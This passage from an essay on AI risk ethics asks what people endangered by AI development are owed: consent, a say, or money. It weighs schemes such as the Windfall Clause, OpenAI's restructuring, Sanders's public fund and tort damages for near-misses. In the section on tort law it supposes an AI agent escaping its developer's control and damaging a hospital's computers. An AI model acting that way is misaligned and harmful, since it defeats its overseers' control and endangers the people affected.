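The paper mentions the imposition of risk only in a list of further arguments, which it doesn't develop. The argument deserves more attention because it applies directly to the islander. Most of the five arguments barely apply to him if he is comfortable, takes no part in world trade and has never contributed to science, but an AI catastrophe could still kill him. Risk also gives him a claim that is harder to reject, since many people doubt that they must help strangers, but few doubt that they owe something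 to strangers they endanger. And it suggests how much he is owed, because the amount he needs to break even depends on *p* and on how much he has to lose. The other arguments leave the size of his share open.

The five arguments support claims that don't depend on risk, because they still apply if *p* is zero or if developers have given everyone their minimum. A benefit that satisfies these claims may not also compensate for the risk. Suppose the farmer's fair share of a safe AI would be four good years. If AI is dangerous and he still gets four, his net prospect at a *p* of 5% is only 1.8. He would need about 6.3 to be as well off as with safe AI. Developers could reply that nobody can offer him safe AI, so he has no claim to be as well off as if they could. That reply is fair if the danger is unavoidable, but not if developers could reduce it by going more slowly.

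Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also treat the claim to benefit from a technology as separate from any right to a say in governing it, though they think such a right probably exists. Someone could therefore receive all the benefits Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue for and still have no influence over the danger.

### Asking eight billion people

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who reaches a bridge as it begins to lift. He offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse, but the driver at least asks. Sam Altman has asked hardly any of the people whose lives his models may put at risk. Häggström's nearest precedent is the first nuclear test, in 1945. Physicists who had checked whether it might ignite the atmosphere thought this very unlikely but recommended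 further work, and the project went ahead anyway.

Paying someone doesn't replace getting their permission. If a man takes his neighbour's car for the weekend and leaves $500 on her doorstep, he has still taken it without her permission, even if she would happily have rented it to him for $300.

But requiring everyone's consent would forbid almost every policy, as Hansson found with driving. Häggström doesn't think the medical idea of informed consent fits projects like building AI, because a patient can refuse an operation without stopping anyone else from having it, while one person who refused to share the risk of AI would stop the project for everyone. The requirement could also block a pause, since people who would die waiting for a cure wouldn't agree to one, and then neither building nor waiting would be allowed.

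Philosophers who believe in a right against risk have tried to avoid this paralysis. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) examines two of their strategies. One counts only risks above some threshold as violations, and the other allows people to infringe the right if they compensate. The paper argues that both have serious practical problems, and that the right may be untenable without a good account of the threshold. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, proposes judging risk by how abnormal a harm would be as well as how probable. A crash caused by a careful driver is abnormal because it calls for special explanation. An escape by an AI system that its own developers say they can't fully control would call for much less. This helps explain why people accept traffic and worry about AI, but it doesn't give governments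 a numerical limit to enforce.

Häggström's alternative is democratic consent, given in elections where AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In August 2025, he thought neither condition was met. Even if both were, the result would depend on who could vote. Suppose the world has one investor, 19 office workers and 80 farmers, and everyone votes according to their own net prospect at a *p* of 5%. If developers keep the gains, a worldwide vote goes 80 to 20 against building AI. If only the investor and the office workers vote, because they live in the country with the AI companies, it goes 20 to 0 in favour. If the farmers were guaranteed 2.2 good years each and the others still came out ahead, the worldwide vote would be unanimously in favour. Payment can therefore help to win the farmers' consent, provided they can vote.

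Nobody has held such a vote, and surveys are a weak substitute, but they suggest that many people have not knowingly agreed to the risk. The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaigning non-profit, asks people to name three events that could cause human extinction within a century. It classed 34% of Americans as aware of the risk from AI because they listed AI or something similar. This may be an underestimate, since a person can know about a danger and still list three others. But Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic in September 2026, after millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely debate the odds of extinction, and people so shocked by this can hardly have consented to the risk.

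An Australian survey comes closer to measuring what people would accept. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports that 94% of Australians expect AI to meet the safety standards of aviation. He compares this with expert forecasts that put the risk from current AI development at about 4,000 times what those standards allow. This is good evidence that Australians don't endorse the present danger, but it is easy to ask for high standards when a survey doesn't mention what people would have to give up for them. The survey also doesn't show what risk they would accept in return for longer lives or a share of the profits, and Australians are much more like the office worker than the farmer.

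Public alarm is an unreliable guide to people's judgments about risk. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 respondents and found that existential risk was the theme least likely to mobilise them, across all demographic groups. Messages about jobs and children mobilised people most. A politician seeking votes would therefore talk about jobs, and could win without learning what risk of death voters would accept.

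### Paid but still powerless

Some people would still have a complaint if they were paid generously for bearing a risk. *Dominating Risk Impositions* (Maheshwari and Nyholm 2022) discusses residents of Chandler, Arizona, who threw rocks at self-driving cars that Google was testing there and slashed their tyres. One car had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy, and his mother complained that nobody had asked the family whether they wanted to be part of the test.

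Maheshwari and Nyholm explain this complaint with an idea from republican political theory. One person *dominates* another if he can interfere with her choices at will and with impunity, even if he never does. The standard example is a slave whose kind master lets him do as he likes but could stop at any time. On their account, a company that decides how much danger other people face, without answering to them, has the same kind of power. Paying those people doesn't remove this power, so they may still be dominated.

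A voluntary gift from an AI company would leave the girl in Azerbaijan in much the same position as the slave, because the company could stop giving next year. A legal right to the money would be better, and some power over the decision to build AI would be better still. The developer's own exposure to the danger doesn't make it acceptable to impose it on others. Maheshwari and Nyholm argue that two reckless drunk drivers can dominate each other, because each gains power over whether the other lives.

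An obvious worry is that this condemns far too much, since someone who throws a frisbee in a park also puts strangers at slight risk without asking them. Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that domination is only one reason against an activity, and the benefits of frisbee and driving can outweigh it. They deny that this is true of the cars in Chandler, but they don't explain how to weigh benefits against domination. A defender of AI could argue that a cure for cancer outweighs a good deal of domination. So the account supports giving the girl a say as well as a payment, but it doesn't establish that building AI without her say is always wrong.

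A person exposed to the risk can have a say without everyone taking part directly in the decision. For example, her government could belong to a body with the power to stop the launch of an AI system. She would still depend on officials, but she and her neighbours could contest what they did.

### Rights that are not for sale

The law protects different things in different ways, as Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed pointed out in 1972. Normally, nobody may take a woman's house unless she agrees to a price. A government that needs the land for a road may take it without her agreement if it pays a price that a court considers fair. Nobody may buy her vote, even if she wants to sell it. Exposing people to a danger without their consent and compensating them for it treats their safety like land needed for a road. That seems acceptable for a little extra noise or smoke, but extinction would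 be a far greater loss than a kidney, which no decent court would let a company take from someone even at a fair price.

Under Steigleder's theory, payment might not always be enough. He generally permits risks of moderate harm, risks of harm that the agent can make good, and risks that the agent can control. Uncontrolled or catastrophic risks are wrong unless the people affected consent, a more basic right takes priority, or a practice that involves the risk protects everyone's rights better than they could be protected without it. Money is not a separate justification. It can persuade people to consent, but consent is not always sufficient. An employer may not expose a poor man to dangerous chemicals when safer production is fairly easy, even if the man agrees because he has to feed his family. The same applies to a desperate farmer who accepts a small payment.

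The last of Steigleder's justifications is the most promising for developers. AI might protect the farmer's life by preventing pandemics or curing diseases that would otherwise kill him, though higher profits and better chatbots don't protect his life. But Steigleder allows this justification only when people can't prevent the greater danger in a less risky way, so developers would have to show that slower and safer development would not protect the farmer equally well.

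### People who will not live to be paid

Some people will bear the risk and die before the gains arrive. If superintelligence could cause a catastrophe next year but takes ten more years to produce much of value, some 620 million people will die in the meantime at the current rate. For an eighty-year-old widow with eight good years left, the expected loss at a *p* of 5% is 0.4 years, and a payment in ten years is no use to her. It might be worth something to her that her grandchildren will get it, but they need compensation for their own risk.

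Faster development might bring the gains soon enough for the widow to benefit, but it may also raise *p* for everyone, including her grandchildren. Paying her now would meet her claim without speeding up development.

Anthropic could compensate people who bear the risk before it builds superintelligence, though developers may say they can't share gains they haven't made yet. Its staff are already getting rich, and it could give away some of the money investors have paid for a share of its expected profits. A payment of $100 to everyone alive would cost $800 billion, more than half of what Anthropic was worth at its IPO. For a farmer who lives on $3 a day, $100 is about a month's income. Even if he valued that income as much as an extra month of life, it would be enough only if *p* were about 1.2% or less. At 5%, he would need nearly twenty times as much, so reducing the danger may be the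 least expensive way to give him what he is owed.

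## Whether existing schemes would share the gains fairly

Most of the schemes that companies and governments have proposed would share money rather than reduce the danger. Five questions help in judging them:

- Whom does the scheme cover?
- How much would reach a person outside the countries that build AI?
- When would it pay?
- Who controls it?
- Can anyone enforce it?

Answering the second question requires a target amount. At a *p* of 5%, the farmer needs 1.62 extra good years if he is compensated beforehand, or 1.71 if he is compensated only on success. If he lives on $3 a day and values a year's income as much as a year of life, an assumption that favors the schemes, he needs about $1,800 or $1,900. Each scheme can be compared with this target by dividing its money equally among eight billion people, though few schemes would divide it that way.

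### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed that AI companies sign a contract now to give away part of any historically unprecedented profits they make later. One reason, given in an earlier conference paper (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), is that humanity at large will have borne the risk of the innovations that led to those profits. This reason applies well to the farmer.

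The amount a company owes depends on its annual pre-tax profit as a share of world output. The brackets work like those of an income tax. The last column assumes world output of $120 trillion.

| Profit as a share of world output | Rate on profit within the bracket | Yearly payment per person at the top of the bracket |
|---|---|---|
| 0% to 0.1% | 0% | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $1.35 |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $271 |
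| 10% to 100% | 50% | About $7,000, in theory |

O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when they expect world output to be $268 trillion. The company would owe nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2,412 billion and 20% of the remaining $2,320 billion, for a total of $488.12 billion. The UN expects about ten billion people by then, so an equal split would give each person $49 a year in 2010 dollars.

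In today's economy, the farmer would need about $47 a year for his remaining 40 years. One company would have to earn roughly $3 trillion every year to pay that much. Google's parent company, Alphabet, made about $130 billion in 2025 and would owe each person a few cents. Anthropic, which made an operating loss in the first half of 2026, would owe nothing.

A company can also make its owners very rich without declaring a profit, as Anthropic has. O'Keefe and colleagues consider a version based on a company's market value rather than its profit, and call it especially promising. They worry that a company might then owe money in a year when it had no profits to pay with. It could pay in new shares, as they also suggest.

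Companies might sign because the promise costs them so little. It is cheap mainly because they will probably never have to pay. For a company with a 1% chance of earning the $5 trillion in 2060 and every year after, O'Keefe and colleagues put the expected cost at about $650 million in 2019, though their stated discount rate of 10% seems to give more like $1.1 billion. A large company could afford either amount.

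O'Keefe and colleagues grant that taxing the windfall might be better overall, but they argue that a contract needs only a company's agreement, not a political majority, and can send money across borders. The ability to send money abroad matters a great deal to the farmer, since a tax collected in California would mostly benefit Americans. *Democratising AI* (2023) also warns that taxes may not be enough if a few laboratories monopolise the profits.

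Because the clause is a contract, it would be easier to enforce than a public promise to benefit humanity. The body that distributes the money could sue a company that failed to pay, and the contract could cover subsidiaries so that companies couldn't hide profits there. O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest letting people elect some of the distributors or challenge them in court, which would give the girl some say over the money. But they leave open whether to divide the money by person or by country. No major AI company is known to have signed such a clause.

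### OpenAI's profit cap and its foundation

OpenAI made a similar promise. When it created a for-profit company in 2019, it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, so someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. Anything above the cap would go to the non-profit that controlled the company. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes the non-profit's mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity".

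The cap lasted six years. In October 2025 OpenAI turned the for-profit into a public benefit corporation, which removed the cap, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control*. The non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation, which kept control and received shares worth about $130 billion, according to Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*. That was 26% of the company. The foundation will also get more shares if the company's value reaches a milestone, but Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* says OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many.

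Not For Private Gain, a campaign group, notes that the foundation no longer gets any profits above the cap. Whether it made a good trade depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. Let *C* be the most that all capped investors together could have taken out, and *V* the total value that goes to the company's owners. If the non-profit got nothing until investors reached the cap, it would have received *V* − *C*. It now gets 0.26*V*, ignoring the extra shares. The old terms are better for it when *V* is more than about 1.35 times *C*. Here are the results with an invented *C* of $1 trillion:

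| Total value, *V* | Non-profit's part under the cap | Foundation's part now |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $0 | $0.26 trillion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $0.52 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

So the foundation gave up a chance at an enormous sum for a stake that has value today. Someone who may die before superintelligence produces any returns could reasonably prefer the new terms. But the cap would have been worth most if AI made a few investors extremely rich, which is also when the farmer's complaint about inequality would be strongest.

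At OpenAI's latest valuation, an undiluted 26% stake would be worth about $325 billion, or $41 per person. The foundation doesn't plan to hand out cash. Maginative's *OpenAI Completes Restructuring* reports that the foundation set aside $25 billion, or about $3 per person, for medical breakthroughs and "AI resilience". A new vaccine could be worth far more than $3 to the girl, and defences against dangerous AI would protect her as much as anyone in San Francisco. But the foundation's board decides what to fund, and she can't vote for the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who reviewed the restructuring and can hold a charity to its purposes.

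A defender of the restructuring can argue that without new money OpenAI would have fallen behind, and a share of its profits would have been worth little to anybody. This argument has some merit, since SoftBank could have cut its investment from $30 billion to $20 billion if OpenAI had kept its old structure, according to eWeek. But investors had a strong reason to want the profit cap removed, and the people it was meant to benefit had no say in the decision.

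### Giving pledges

Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. At the IPO price, that 80% was worth about $111 billion, or $14 for everyone alive. Donors can direct their money to the poorest, which is an advantage over an equal dividend. But if it all went to the poorest 800 million people, each would get about $139, still far less than $1,800.

A promise to give also doesn't ensure that money reaches people when they need it. The best-known example is the Giving Pledge, which Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett started in 2010 for billionaires who intend to give away most of their wealth. Its organisers describe it as a moral commitment rather than a legal contract, and many of its first signatories have grown much richer since. Some of them were probably waiting for a good cause or a higher share price, but people who need help this year can't wait.

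A founder could settle the matter by irrevocably transferring shares to a charity now. But she would still choose the charity, and she might not choose one that helps people like the farmer. Investors have shown little interest in such causes. Gulf News' *AI investment boom leaves social impact behind* describes a white paper that puts AI venture capital at $258.7 billion in 2025 and finds that less than 1% of AI investment goes to social impact.

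### Public funds for one country's public

In June 2026 the American senator Bernie Sanders proposed the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the most ambitious of the public schemes. It would require AI companies with more than $200 million in yearly sales to hand over new shares until the government held half of each company. A public fund would own the shares and could pay out 5% of its value each year. The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Unveils Plan for Public Ownership of AI* reports that the fund would be worth about $7 trillion and pay each American more than $1,000 a year.

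Because the fund would take shares, it wouldn't have to wait for profits. If it instead paid 5 per cent of its $7 trillion, or $350 billion, to everyone in the world each year, each person would get about $44 a year. Over 40 years this would come to $1,750, which is close to what the farmer needs. This figure is optimistic because the shares might lose value once the government took half of them. Still, it suggests that if a scheme covered people worldwide, developers' wealth could pay for much of their compensation.

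Sanders's fund wouldn't cover the farmer, who lives abroad, even if his grandparents' letters were in the training data. The bill's findings state that wealth from AI "must benefit humanity", because AI is built on humanity's collective knowledge. But the payments go to "the American people", and the fund is meant to secure a decent standard of living for everyone "in the United States", which might include an immigrant in Ohio.

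OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) promises that advanced AI will benefit "everyone", but the public wealth fund it proposes has the same limit. According to The Next Web (2026), AI companies would provide part of the fund's initial money, and the fund would pay returns directly to American citizens. Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* mentions July 2026 reports that Sam Altman had discussed giving the government 5% of OpenAI. In Britain, Byrne's *A Piece of the Machine* (2026) called for a National AI Dividend Fund. None of these plans appears to have become law, and Roll Call (2026) considered Sanders's bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress.

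The idea has supporters on the right too. In June, President Trump spoke of AI executives "giving back something to the public" and promised that "the public will become very rich" (Prospect's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*). His administration already holds stakes in 41 companies, acquired without approval from Congress (CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*). But owning shares doesn't oblige a government to pay the public a dividend.

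Critics of public ownership mostly worry about Americans. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, responded to Sanders's bill by saying that "asset seizure is evil" (PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public*). The New Republic is more sympathetic but objects that the fund would tie taxpayers to the success of the AI companies. This objection is more serious for the farmer, because a yearly dividend would raise the break-even risk of American voters and leave his unchanged. The people with the most power to slow AI down would then have a new reason not to.

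The bill does contain a partial remedy. A seven-member commission would vote the fund's shares and appoint people to company boards, and it could use these powers to put public safety ahead of profit. Stopping a reckless launch would protect the farmer too. But the president would appoint the commissioners from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, and no commissioner would represent foreigners.

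Defenders of national funds can reply that American politicians answer to American voters, who are unlikely to support a tax whose proceeds go abroad, and that other governments can set up their own funds. They are probably right about how voters would react. But the option of a separate fund doesn't help the girl, because Azerbaijan has no leading AI company to tax. A government that lets its companies endanger people abroad doesn't meet its obligation to them by paying its own citizens.

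### Alaska's oil and the ocean floor

Two older schemes for sharing natural wealth show what happens when a scheme covers a small public and when it covers everyone.

Alaska put part of its oil revenue into a permanent fund in 1976 and has paid dividends since 1982. Each eligible resident got $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025, according to the findings in Sanders's bill. Newcomers, including many lawful immigrants, qualify after living in the state for a full calendar year. Excluding Texans seems fair because Alaska owns the oil, but burning it warms the whole planet, and a family in Bangladesh that loses its fields to the sea gets no dividend. AI dividends for Americans would also leave out people abroad who bear the risk, and the danger would be much larger.

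Even Alaskans don't have a secure right to a particular sum. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half the funding for that year's dividend, and the state's supreme court upheld his veto in 2017. The dividend has still lasted more than forty years, largely because it is popular with voters. People abroad couldn't vote to defend a dividend paid to them, so it would need stronger legal protection.

In 1970 the UN General Assembly declared the ocean floor beyond national jurisdiction to be the common heritage of mankind, and a 1982 treaty created the International Seabed Authority to manage its minerals for the benefit of all. A mining applicant must usually identify two areas of equal estimated value, and the Authority reserves one of them for itself or for developing countries, so a company from a rich country can't simply take the best site.

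By mid-2025 the principle had produced no royalties to share, because the Authority had signed about 30 exploration contracts but hadn't agreed on rules for commercial mining. The United States never joined the treaty, even after a 1994 agreement weakened it to satisfy industrial countries, partly by dropping a duty to transfer mining technology. In April 2025 Trump told officials to speed up seabed mining licences under American law, and a Canadian company soon applied for one. The company had already explored areas reserved for developing countries, with Nauru and Tonga as its sponsors.

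The sums might also be small. Under the same treaty, coastal states must pay a share of the value of some minerals produced on the outer continental shelf. The rate is 1% in a site's sixth year of production and later rises to 7%. At the highest rate, a site that produced $1 billion of minerals a year would yield less than one cent a year for each person in the world.

Supporters of the seabed regime can point out that countries at least agreed on who should benefit before anyone got rich. Agreeing early is much easier than taking money from companies that already have it, but it may be too late to do that for AI. The regime also shows that a powerful enough country can stay outside a universal scheme. An AI treaty without the United States would have the same problem, since most of the companies with gains to share are American.

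### Sharing money, computing power and models

The UN has so far asked for much less than a treaty. In February 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres called for a fund, with a target of $3 billion, to help developing countries build skills, collect data and afford computing power (Anews' *UN chief calls for $3B global AI fund to support developing nations* (2026)). That is less than 50 cents for each person in those countries, and Guterres described it as less than 1% of one technology company's yearly revenue. The fund would be easy to afford, but it falls far short of compensation for a risk to life.

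Other schemes are equally small or make no firm commitments:

- The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme began putting their AI 10 Billion Initiative into practice in October 2026, starting with five countries, according to Whitehead (2026), in *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation*. Even if it raised $1 billion every year, that would be about 65 cents per African.
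- COP31's *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge* recognises that developing countries need finance, data and computing capacity. It is also voluntary and creates "no new obligations".
- Governments held the UN's first global dialogue on AI governance in Geneva in July 2026, but they weren't trying to write a binding treaty (Black Engineer's *Global AI Governance Takes Center Stage*).

Computing power is so concentrated that sharing it would require the agreement of companies or governments in the United States and China. Sharing could still do a lot of good at little cost. For example, a laboratory in Lagos could borrow spare processors at night to train a model that understands local languages, and the processors' owner would lose only some electricity and rental income.

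Many people can't benefit directly from access to models because they are offline, and roughly 670 million had no electricity in 2023. Language is another barrier. Leading speech-recognition systems have an error rate below 6% in English but above 60% in Yoruba, according to Gates Foundation figures cited by Gulf News. People who can't read or type need these systems most, so Yoruba speakers among them would be poorly served.

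A woman without electricity may still benefit from access to a model if the nurse at her clinic has a tablet. Where there is no clinic with a nurse, the same money would do more as a solar panel or a cash payment. Unlike cash, access to the most powerful models can also increase the danger, since a model that helps a doctor design drugs might help a terrorist design a pathogen. And a foreign company or government that lends a model can withdraw it at any time.

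### Damages for near-misses

These schemes all try to share gains, but a court could instead make developers pay for the danger. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil calls a risk *uninsurable* if the damages would be too large for anyone to pay. Because courts couldn't collect those damages after a catastrophe, he proposes in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that they punish near-misses.

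Suppose an AI agent escapes its developer's control, damages a hospital's computers and does $20 million of harm before engineers stop it. An ordinary court would award the hospital $20 million. Weil would add punitive damages if the same failure could easily have caused a catastrophe. Let *u* be the probability that a release causes the catastrophe, *H* the harm it would do, and *w* the probability that the release leads to a near-miss that reaches a court. To make the developer's expected payment equal the expected harm, the punitive damages must be

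*uH* / *w*.

If each of eight billion lives counts as $10 million, *H* is $80,000 trillion. A one in a million chance of extinction then carries an expected harm of $80 billion. If one release in ten produced a near-miss, the damages for each near-miss would be $800 billion. If one in a hundred did, they would be $8 trillion, more than five times what Anthropic was worth at its IPO.

A developer that expected to pay such sums would take much more care, so the scheme could help the girl even if she never received any money. Lowering *p* by one percentage point is worth about 0.4 good years to the farmer, or about $440 on the same generous assumption about his income. This is more than ten times what he would get from an equal split of the OpenAI Foundation's whole stake.

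But the proposal stops working when the expected harm is more than a developer can pay. At a 1% chance of extinction, the expected harm is $800 trillion, nearly seven years of world output. Once a bill exceeds everything a company owns, raising it adds no deterrence. Weil would therefore also require developers to carry insurance. An insurer has a reason to check a system before release and can refuse to cover a reckless one. But insurers can't pay for an extinction either, so requiring full cover would in practice be a ban. US law deals with a smaller version of this problem in nuclear power by limiting liability, currently to about $16 billion per accident, and leaving Congress to decide what to do about any further harm.

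Courts would need new rules as well, because the US Supreme Court suggested in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. Harm of $20 million would therefore normally support less than $200 million in punitive damages. Near-misses may also be poor evidence about *u*. A company that hid its accidents would escape punishment, and the first serious failure might kill everyone.

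Weil's defenders can fairly say that he wants to prevent a catastrophe, not to divide the gains. Punitive damages usually go to whoever brought the case, which here would be the hospital. A legislature could send part of the money to a fund for everyone exposed, as some American states already claim a share of punitive damages for public purposes. The fund would help the girl only if it covered foreigners.

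The table compares the schemes on the five questions. The amounts assume an equal split among everyone alive unless the scheme excludes foreigners.

| Scheme | Who is covered | Amount for a person outside the producing countries | When it pays | Who controls it | Can anyone enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | Possibly everyone | Nothing at Anthropic's current profits; $31 a year if one company earned 2% of world output | After enormous profits | A distributor that the contract names | Yes, by contract, but no major company is known to have signed |
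| OpenAI's profit cap | Humanity, through a non-profit | Nothing until investors reached the cap | After enormous profits | The non-profit's board | OpenAI removed it in 2025 |
| OpenAI Foundation | Humanity, at the board's discretion | $41 once if it gave away everything; $3 from its first commitment | Already possible | The foundation's board | Partly, by two states' attorneys general |
| Sanders's fund | People in the United States | Nothing; $44 a year if it covered the world | Soon after becoming law | Seven American commissioners | Yes, if Congress passes it and approves the payments |
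| Anthropic founders' pledge | Whomever the founders choose | $14 once | When the founders decide | The founders | Not unless they make it binding |
| UN fund for AI | Developing countries | Under 50 cents | When donors contribute | Not settled | No |
| Free or shared models and computing power | People who can get online, and those they help | Help whose value varies widely | Now | Companies and their governments | Rarely |
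| Alaska's oil dividend | Residents of Alaska | Nothing | Every year | The state legislature and governor | Partly, since politicians set the amount |
| Deep-seabed regime | Everyone | Nothing by mid-2025 | After commercial mining begins | An international authority | Only against countries that joined |
| Weil's punitive damages | Whoever sues, though everyone gains from safer AI | Usually no money; about $440 in value to the farmer for each point off *p* | After a near-miss | Courts and insurers | Yes, up to what the developer and its insurer can pay |
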